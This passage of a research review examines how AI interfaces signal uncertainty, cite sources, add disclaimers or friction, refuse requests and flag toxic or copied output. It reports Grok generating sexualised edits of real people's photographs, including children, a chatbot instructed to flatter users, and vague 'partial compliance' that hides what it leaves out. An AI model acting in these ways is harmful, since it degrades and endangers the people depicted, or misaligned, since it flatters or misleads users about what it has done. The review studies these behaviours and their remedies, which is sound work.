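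The single score (d = −0.23) and the diagram (d = −0.40) both made people less sure of their own answers, where d is the difference in standard deviations. These effects are small to moderate. The displays' effect on confidence in the AI is unclear. The planned analysis found no significant differences, with averages of 3.58 for no display and 3.44 for the diagram. A later exploratory analysis reversed the order, with 3.24 for no display and 3.52 for the diagram. The paper's explanation of how the diagram works relies partly on the exploratory figures.

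The experiment also varied more than the level of detail. The highlights used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used percentages the model generated as text, and all three looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method in practice. But we can't tell how much of each effect came from the level of detail. The results apply only to these three displays, and a heatmap of better estimates might work differently.

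### Variation between answers

An interface can also show several answers and let the reader compare them. Readers can then see for themselves how much the answers agree, without relying on a percentage that might be wrong. But in the small experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, showing ten answers made no significant difference to trust, and participants disagreed about what the variety meant. Several answers also take longer to read than one, and the reader has to notice which differences matter.

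Answers can also vary from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the replies on factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency. Transparency included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty, acknowledged its limits and cited good sources.

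Many of the chatbots' replies were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. They attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent over time, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

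With only 22 questions, the benchmark is a poor guide to how often chatbots go wrong in general. It is more useful for identifying kinds of error that the model's own confidence could miss. A benefit rate that was correct for years may appear in thousands of training documents, so the model can give the old figure a very high probability after the government changes it. Repeated answers would also give the old figure. Similarly, a chatbot can state a rule without saying that it applies only in England. Every word of that answer can be probable, so highlighting improbable words would not reveal the missing caveat. For such questions, the date of the source or a note such as "rules differ in Scotland" would help more than a percentage.

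### When a cue helps

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest if we consider what a user gains from checking. Checking an answer is worthwhile when

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that the user's check would reveal and correct the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, an uncorrected error wastes two hours, and the user would catch half of the errors they looked for. Checking then pays if the answer has more than about an 8 percent chance of being wrong (5/(0.5 × 120)). A cue that raises the user's estimate from 1 to 4 percent shouldn't change what they do, but one that raises it to 20 percent should.

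The cue has to estimate p well and, above all, separate likely errors from the rest. Kim and colleagues review encouraging results from older systems, where this was easier. In one experiment, showing the uncertainty in house valuations made people slow down and think analytically. In another, numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions. When researchers varied how well a music recommender's stated confidence matched its accuracy, accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce what current systems might display, so they did not select or calibrate their scores for quality. Their null result for accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what a well-calibrated cue could do. Some participants noticed that the displayed certainty was a poor guide to answer quality,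 and others said they didn't understand where the numbers came from.

How often users are right when they reject a model's answer depends on what they know. This explains why, when Steyvers and colleagues selected hedges that matched the model's confidence, people got better at recognising doubtful answers but did not answer more questions correctly. Participants were choosing among four options on specialist subjects, with only their own knowledge and the model's explanation to go on. Overall, they followed the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could look up answers they doubted, and those who saw first-person hedges did better.

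But web access isn't always enough. Participants in the 2026 experiment also had it, and one who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident still got only half the answers right. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that on hard questions a cue needs to come with help in understanding the evidence. They also suspect that their participants were already sceptical, and a cue adds little for people who would have checked anyway. Many participants said they knew about hallucination and checked answers even without a display.

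A more specific warning can reduce how much the user has to check. A patient who is told "This answer may be wrong" has to check a whole page of medical advice, but if the software marks the dose, the patient has only one number to check. This helps only if the software marks the right number. If the dose is wrong and the software highlights an unusual adjective instead, the patient may spend their time checking the adjective and then take the wrong dose with more confidence than if nothing had been highlighted.

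## Sources, disclaimers and deliberate friction

An uncertainty cue can tell users which answers to doubt, but they still have to do the checking. Designers can make checking easier with good links from claims to their sources. They can also display a disclaimer, which reminds people that errors happen and tells them to check, but doesn't reduce the effort involved. Another option is to add friction, a step that makes everyone spend some of that effort up front by stopping to think before they accept an answer, in the hope that they will then look more closely.

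### Links and explanations

Most chatbots support an answer with an explanation, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the two. They gave 308 people in the United States eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

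| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without links or explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most of a pilot group got wrong. Adding only links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas adding explanations made them more likely to accept both.

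Whether an assistant should add an explanation to its links depends on how accurate it is. With Theta, links alone produced the most correct decisions, though only just (52.6 percent, against 51.5 percent with both). But explanations help people accept right answers. If people reacted to a more accurate assistant in the same way, adding an explanation would lead to more correct decisions once the assistant was right more than about 57 percent of the time.

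The links helped even though people seldom opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did, and people opened at least one link on about 26 percent of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't open one. They also took about twice as long. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

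### Unopened links

Links make an answer look researched, so they can affect what people believe even if nobody opens them. Participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers without them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Ibrahim and colleagues count citations among the features that let a model imitate an expert.

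A link to a source can increase belief in a falsehood. Suppose 60 percent of users would accept a false answer without a link. With a link, a quarter of users open it, and only 30 percent of them accept the answer. The other three quarters assume the page supports the claim, and 75 percent of them accept it. Overall acceptance rises to about 64 percent (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 75), even though it halves among those who open the link.

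With Theta the benefit outweighed the harm, but Theta's links were good. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested bad links. They took answers to nine questions from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and showed them to 4,927 people in the United States. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, whereas highlighting uncertain text lowered it by 0.157. Replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one lowered trust by only 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant.

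Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, but their experiment shows only that people overlook a bad link, not that a bad link makes them believe something false. The researchers changed only one link in each answer, and they left the two answers in which they had found errors out of this comparison. The evidence is stronger for broken links than for irrelevant ones, which appeared in only two of the answers. The margin of error for irrelevant links is wide enough that one could have cancelled the whole gain in trust from references. That gain was also very small, and the researchers measured people's opinions of the answers, not decisions based on them.

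People still leave many links unopened. In an experiment on everyday decisions, participants opened a source for 46 percent of answers, or 37 percent if the assistant had first asked them questions (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Is That Clear?*). They knew their task was to evaluate the answers, so people who just want to book a hotel may well open fewer sources.

Software can do some of the source checking itself, by detecting broken links before the answer appears and comparing each linked page with the claim it is cited for. Companies that leave both checks to the reader could be criticized for making customers do avoidable work.

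### Contradictions and unsupported claims

Some wrong answers include evidence that they are wrong. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave the country's population as around 213 million, about half the continent's population, which it gave as around 430 million. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with those answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

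Readers therefore noticed some contradictions, but usually accepted the answer anyway. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, Kim and colleagues sensibly suggest that software could look for contradictions and highlight them. A contradiction is a more specific warning than a low token probability, because the reader can see what is wrong without leaving the page.

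Unsupported claims are hard to spot because an ordinary link leaves the reader to find the relevant passage in a document that may be many pages long. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does part of this work for readers of research papers. It splits both the papers and the model's answer into individual claims, matches them, and shows which of the answer's claims have support in the papers, which have none, and what the answer left out.

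The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links from sentences to sources for the other. With PaperTrail, their average trust in the model was lower, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they did not edit the draft more. The researchers measured reliance as

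reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / length of the longer version)

so a draft that nobody touched scores 1. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Matching claims to evidence may still be useful despite this result. Correcting the one false number in a draft is an important edit, but it barely changes the score. The researchers did not measure whether the final drafts contained fewer errors, and with 26 people they could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per draft, the software was slow, and more than half mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary links.

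PaperTrail can also make mistakes. In tests of its first step, finding the claims in a text, it recovered 88 percent of the reference claims in one collection and 62 percent in another. If it misses a claim, the reader gets no warning about that claim.

Lower trust is not an improvement in itself. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

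### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

A disclaimer is much easier to build than PaperTrail and takes up less of the screen. Even so, disclaimers have become rare in models' medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They checked the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice.

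| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is probably real, but the 2022 figure is an unreliable baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were concentrated in one subject. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those about the safety and interactions of medicines, where a wrong answer can be just as dangerous. The researchers also used the models through APIs, so they would not have seen any notice that an app always displays below its text box.

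Their definition of a disclaimer was also strict. It excluded advice to consult a doctor because such advice doesn't disclose the model's limitations. But for a patient with chest pain, being told to see a doctor today is more useful than being told that they are talking to an AI.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 average doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included a disclaimer in 26.9 percent of its answers about mammograms and 68.8 percent of those about chest X-rays.

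Image models that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). The researchers consider this a safety concern and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is, though a disclaimer would protect patients only if they acted on it.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a general disclaimer with 400 people. In one task, participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time. For some, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Others saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

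The researchers considered only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, because reliance can't be measured when the two agree. They then divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice at the same rate.

| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
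|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Of the three versions, only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). It didn't do so in a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The researchers compared each version with ordinary advice on many measures, so one result just under the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

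Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times, while a daily chatbot user may see the same one thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong.

A larger experiment found that a warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. The simplest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that such agreement had harmed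 people's relationships and well-being.

The explicit banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. The banners did not measurably reduce people's belief that they had been in the right (d = −0.08 and −0.09) or make them more willing to apologise or make amends. Small benefits remain possible, since the margins of error for the belief extend to about d = −0.2. The experiment concerned flattery, and people may find praise harder to discount than a wrong date. The researchers raise the question of whether warnings about hallucination have the same limits, but do not answer it.

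A disclaimer can even make some people trust AI more. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant felt that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and so trusted the information more. Participants also rated how much disclaimers had influenced them. For AI-generated information, the average rating was 3.11 among those who saw a banner at the top of the page and 3.12 among those who saw no disclaimer. These ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do, because people who saw no disclaimer can't have been influenced by one. The researchers' suggestion that people overlook familiar banners is still plausible.

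### A disclaimer in court

A disclaimer may protect a company even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because a court may ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the output. A Georgia state court considered that question in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost without a trial.

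The court gave several reasons, each sufficient by itself. It held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he had supplied, and OpenAI warned users that its output could be wrong. Riehl had also soon established that the accusation was false. Walters failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and he could not. He had also suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

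The case gives only limited support to the idea that a disclaimer shields a company, because Riehl neither believed the accusation nor published it. The court would have faced a harder question if a reader had believed it and passed it on to Walters's employer. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The court treated warnings as part of what a reasonable reader takes into account, but people in experiments often see a warning and follow the output anyway. The law can reasonably hold readers to a higher standard than they meet in practice when they suffer from their own mistakes. That argument is weaker in defamation, where the harm falls on someone who never saw the warning.

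### Making people pause

People can ignore links and warnings, so some designers add a step that users cannot skip. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function.

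Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied deliberate friction to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. These steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people rated the most helpful designs lowest.

A more recent form of friction left the final answer out of GPT-4o's advice, so participants could not copy an answer without some thought. On the logic questions, they had to work out which option the argument supported. In the jar task, they saw the intermediate steps of a calculation and had to do the last step themselves.

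With the friction, the share of bad advice people followed on the logic questions fell from 56 to 37 percent, more than it did with the disclaimer. The share of good advice they followed also fell, from 66 to 58 percent, though this could be chance. If these figures are right and 90 of every 100 pieces of advice were good, the friction would prevent about two mistakes and lose about seven improvements. As with uncertainty cues, this trade-off gets worse as the model gets better.

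The cost was clearer in the jar task. To measure how far people moved toward the advice, the researchers calculated

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. When the researchers counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, withholding the final number cut the use of bad advice from 85 to 57 percent and the use of good advice from 91 to 67 percent. People became less willing to use any advice but hardly better at choosing which advice to use.

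Participants also spent far longer on the advice. In the jar task, the ratio of that time to the time they had spent on their first answer nearly doubled. They also found the advice less helpful, as they did with the disclaimer, which added almost no time.

These experiments may underestimate the value of friction in ordinary use. Everyone, including the comparison group, had to think through an answer alone before seeing any advice, which is one of the steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021. Someone who pastes a question straight into a chatbot skips that step and might gain more from added friction.

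Given these drawbacks, designers should probably save friction for decisions where an error would be serious and the user can detect it. Asking a nurse to enter the dose from the prescription before giving a drug takes a few seconds and could reveal a discrepancy. A similar step before every answer about cooking times would mainly teach people to click through it.

### Questions before the answer

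Some assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether a traveller prefers a quiet hotel or a central one. People may like this form of friction, which slows them down and makes them think about what they want. But the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it can also make them check the answer less.

In one experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, and its recommendation followed their replies. The others got a recommendation straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People could find the error by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements beside it.

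| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood their requirements better and saw less need to double-check its work, but their general trust in it was not significantly higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves, and then reads a plan for doing so, may not look at the delivery date again.

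Part of the extra acceptance was justified, however, because people who answered questions received recommendations that fit their preferences, while the other group received options chosen at random. People who had not answered questions asked for a change because of their preferences in 19 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for those who had. Someone who rejected a faulty recommendation may simply have disliked the lock. People who had answered questions accepted the faulty paragraph itself 66 percent of the time and the others 57 percent, but this difference was not significant. The difference in how often people described the error in a written request (30 and 38 percent) was not significant either.

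Stronger evidence comes from comparing errors within the group that answered questions. People described the error 23 percent of the time when it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 37 percent of the time when it was elsewhere. The experiment cannot show whether the conversation or the personalised text caused this difference, because the assistant tailored the same parts it asked about.

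A designer who wants people to check an answer has to make them pause after they receive it. A question beforehand improves the request but comes too early to help anyone find an error. Zheng and colleagues propose two changes that their experiment did not test. The software could ask the user afterwards to compare the plan with the original requirements. It could also check most carefully the parts of a recommendation that it has asked about, since users are likely to read those with the least suspicion.

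## Blocking and flagging toxic or copied output

Links, disclaimers and pauses leave readers to find the faults in an answer themselves. Software can often check for toxic or copied output by scoring the text with a classifier or comparing it with existing works. The designer then has to decide what the user sees when the check finds something.

| Response | What the user learns | What the user doesn't see |
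|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | At most, that the product blocked something | The output, and often the reason |
| Replace it with a new answer | Nothing, unless the product labels the change | That a first answer failed the check |
| Blur it behind a warning | What kind of content it is | The content, until they click |
| Show it with a notice | The output and the concern about it | Nothing |
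| Offer an alternative | What help the product will give | Whatever the alternative leaves out |

The right response depends on who needs protection. Blurring a violent picture spares viewers who would rather not see it, and a historian can still click through. Blurring doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone has turned into pornography, because the person who asked for the picture will click through. A notice works well for copied code, since many licences allow reuse if the user credits the author. But a notice beside a stranger's telephone number doesn't protect the stranger, because the user can already see the number.

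### How people react to a refusal

When a product withholds an answer, the wording of the refusal affects how people react to it. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles: a brief denial without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and another covered requests its policies ruled out. People found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

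Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also varied the user's motive in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, with a reason for making each one. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want jokes to turn against a particular group. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, a full answer, or "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable details.

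The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended mainly on whether the reply matched what people expected. Every kind of refusal lowered the ratings compared with a full answer, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models used partial compliance less often than other refusals. One likely reason is that reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training, often ranked it last.

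These ratings don't measure safety. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, so a company that followed only the ratings would never refuse a request. The researchers screened every reply to remove harmful content, so the experiment could not show whether partial answers sometimes reveal too much. Participants were also role-playing and saw only one reply to each request.

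Partial compliance can also mislead users, and this might easily not show up in a rating given straight after the reply. The researchers define it as a deliberately vague reply with no statement of refusal, which creates an "illusion of compliance". A user with an innocent question may conclude that the model knows nothing more, or that the vague answer is complete. A product could give the same general information and add that it has left out the details. The experiment did not test that combination, so it is unknown how much of the goodwill would remain.

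Giving a reason can also cause offence. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbot refusals make moral judgements even though they open with an apology. Someone who asks about slurs in order to moderate a forum may resent a lecture on respect. In some settings, the effect of a refusal lasts longer than one message. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health conversations as experiences that develop over the exchange, whereas most experiments ask people to rate a single reply.

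### Training models to help in part

OpenAI has post-trained its models to give partial help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the reason with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The company's o3 model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, because it had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent.

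Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each reply earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 but seriously violates the policy, so that s is 0. It earns nothing. A bare refusal might have a perfect safety score but a helpfulness of 0.1, so it earns 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives might earn 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general guidance on restricted topics, and to offer something else when it has to refuse.

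GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, declined to give the fireworks details, explained why, and offered other help, such as a list of questions for a supplier. This response is more candid than the partial compliance in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues because the user knows what is missing.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their replies to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real ChatGPT use. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They rated the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model's reply more helpful in 30 percent. The share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

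Automated graders scored replies to a wider range of about 9,000 prompts, including hate speech and erotic content. Safety improved noticeably for malicious requests involving hate but became slightly worse for those involving illegal acts. Across all malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the graders had to give a bare refusal the lowest score. OpenAI also tested its own method, and neither evaluation tracked what people did with the answers. The results are good evidence that the replies improved, but they don't show that fewer people suffered abuse or committed crimes.

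Safe completion changes the model rather than the interface, but an interface can use the same idea. If someone asks for an insulting message to a former colleague, the product can decline to write the insults and offer to draft a firm complaint. That won't satisfy a user who wants to degrade the colleague.

### The restrictions on Grok

A company can also restrict a whole feature instead of judging each request. X and xAI had reason to do so in January 2026, when Grok was altering photographs of real people on request. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to undress children or place them in sexualised positions, and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. According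 to Computer Weekly, 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

Cress and McMahon (2026) reported for the BBC, in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, that X referred journalists to a statement from the start of January directed at users who prompted illegal content. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Two days later, xAI limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

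Companities can apply such a limit to everyone, to certain accounts or in certain countries. Restricting image editing to paying customers gives the company a better record of who asked for what, which may deter some people. But a subscriber can still make the picture, and it harms the person in it just as much. A limit by country follows the law more closely. Ofcom pointed out that platforms can protect people in the UK without changing what users elsewhere see. That helps people in the UK who might come across an illegal picture, but it does little for a woman in Leeds if a user abroad can still edit her photograph and share it outside Britain. To protect her, the company has to block that kind of edit for everyone.

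Even when a limit applies to every user, people may be able to avoid it by using the same model through another service. Ofcom described X's measures as applying to the Grok account on X, but people can also use Grok as a separate service. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another, search results and pornography, so it may not cover a picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation. Other laws cover some of what the Act does not. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, and the country's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry into X and xAI.

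Limiting what a generator can create matters because later checks may not detect a new picture. Many services look for abuse images by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and a picture that Grok has just made is not yet among them.

The January episode shows that a company can restrict a feature within days once regulators press it, but not how much harm the restriction prevented. Ofcom's statements in January and February contain no count of the images people made afterwards. AI Forensics' sample could serve as a baseline, but a fair comparison would have to repeat the same method and check whether users had moved to other tools. Vergnolle considers the European Commission's investigation, which began on 26 January, a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026.

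### How Copilot flags copied code

To detect copied output, software has to compare it with existing material. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, checks its suggestions against code that others have published. The first version of this check, introduced in June 2022, let programmers block suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). In 2023, GitHub began testing an alternative that shows the match and where it comes from (GitHub, 2023).

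The check now works as follows, according to GitHub:

1. The model proposes some code.
2. Software takes the proposal together with the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, and searches an index of every public repository (project folder) on GitHub.
3. If it finds a match and the user or their employer has chosen to block matches, it discards the proposal.
4. If they have chosen to allow matches, Copilot shows the proposal. When the programmer accepts it, the software logs links to the matching files and names the licence, if it has found one.

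In Copilot's chat window, the notice comes at the end of the reply. The programmer can then credit the author, follow the licence or delete the code.

A programmer who blocks Copilot suggestions that match existing code never learns which project the code came from, because Copilot produces references only when matches are allowed. Even then, it gives the reference for a suggestion in the editor only after the programmer accepts it, when the code is already in the file.

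The blocking setting also doesn't apply to Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent keeps matching code and highlights it in the session log. A company that has chosen to block matches could still receive copied code unless somebody reads the logs.

Copilot typically finds matches in public GitHub repositories for less than 1 percent of its suggestions. The search misses code copied from private repositories or from outside GitHub, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered. The match rate doesn't measure how many programmers open the references or comply with the licences, so it is not evidence that flagging reduces infringement.

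### How OLMoTrace links answers to training text

Copilot searches published code, whether or not the model was trained on it. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches a model's actual training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data anyone can inspect. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

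To search so much text quickly, the software sorts every position in it in advance by the words that follow, so that finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Once the model has answered, OLMoTrace carries out five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
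3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the prompt and the answer, and highlights the runs on the screen.

The software measures how distinctive a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 2 percent of the text give 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Two tokens that each occur once in a million give one in a trillion, so the software selects the shorter run. On average, the search took about 4.5 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens.

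OLMoTrace doesn't block or change the output, but readers can click a highlighted run of words to open the document that contains it, often with its web address. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The story was less original than it looked, but the fan fiction may have borrowed the phrase too.

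A highlight is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. It can cover only part of a sentence, far less than the 50 tokens researchers usually require before calling a text memorised. The document beside it may also have little to do with the answer. Liu and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, found that only 63 percent of the top-ranked documents were relevant. They warn against treating a document as the cause of an answer or as support for it.

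The OLMoTrace paper acknowledges that the tool may expose copyrighted, personal or toxic text in the training data. A reader who opens a document can see 500 tokens of it, which may be much more than the model repeated. The extra text is helpful context when the document is an old speech, but if the page contains someone's home address, the tool could disclose more than the output did. Developers who keep their training data secret could run a similar search internally, but they could not show readers the documents without revealing that data.

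### Near copies and innocent matches

Both tools look for exact matches, so small changes can make them miss a copy. If a programmer or a model renames the variables in a piece of code, the match breaks at each new name. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how highly OLMoTrace ranked the true source after such changes. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method. It did better than the rival on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable.

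A filter for exact copies would also miss prose reproduced with small differences. Cooper and colleagues found passages that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but a more than 85 percent chance of reproducing with such differences. Paraphrase is even harder to detect, because a scene-by-scene summary of a novel may share hardly any long phrases with it.

Looser matching would catch more copies, but it would also flag more text that only resembles an earlier work. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 on a standard measure of word overlap. They cautioned that this threshold could miss real copies and include false ones. A designer who blocks matches has to choose a strict rule or accept many mistakes, but one who only shows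 a notice can use a looser rule, since a mistaken notice takes up only a few seconds of the user's time.

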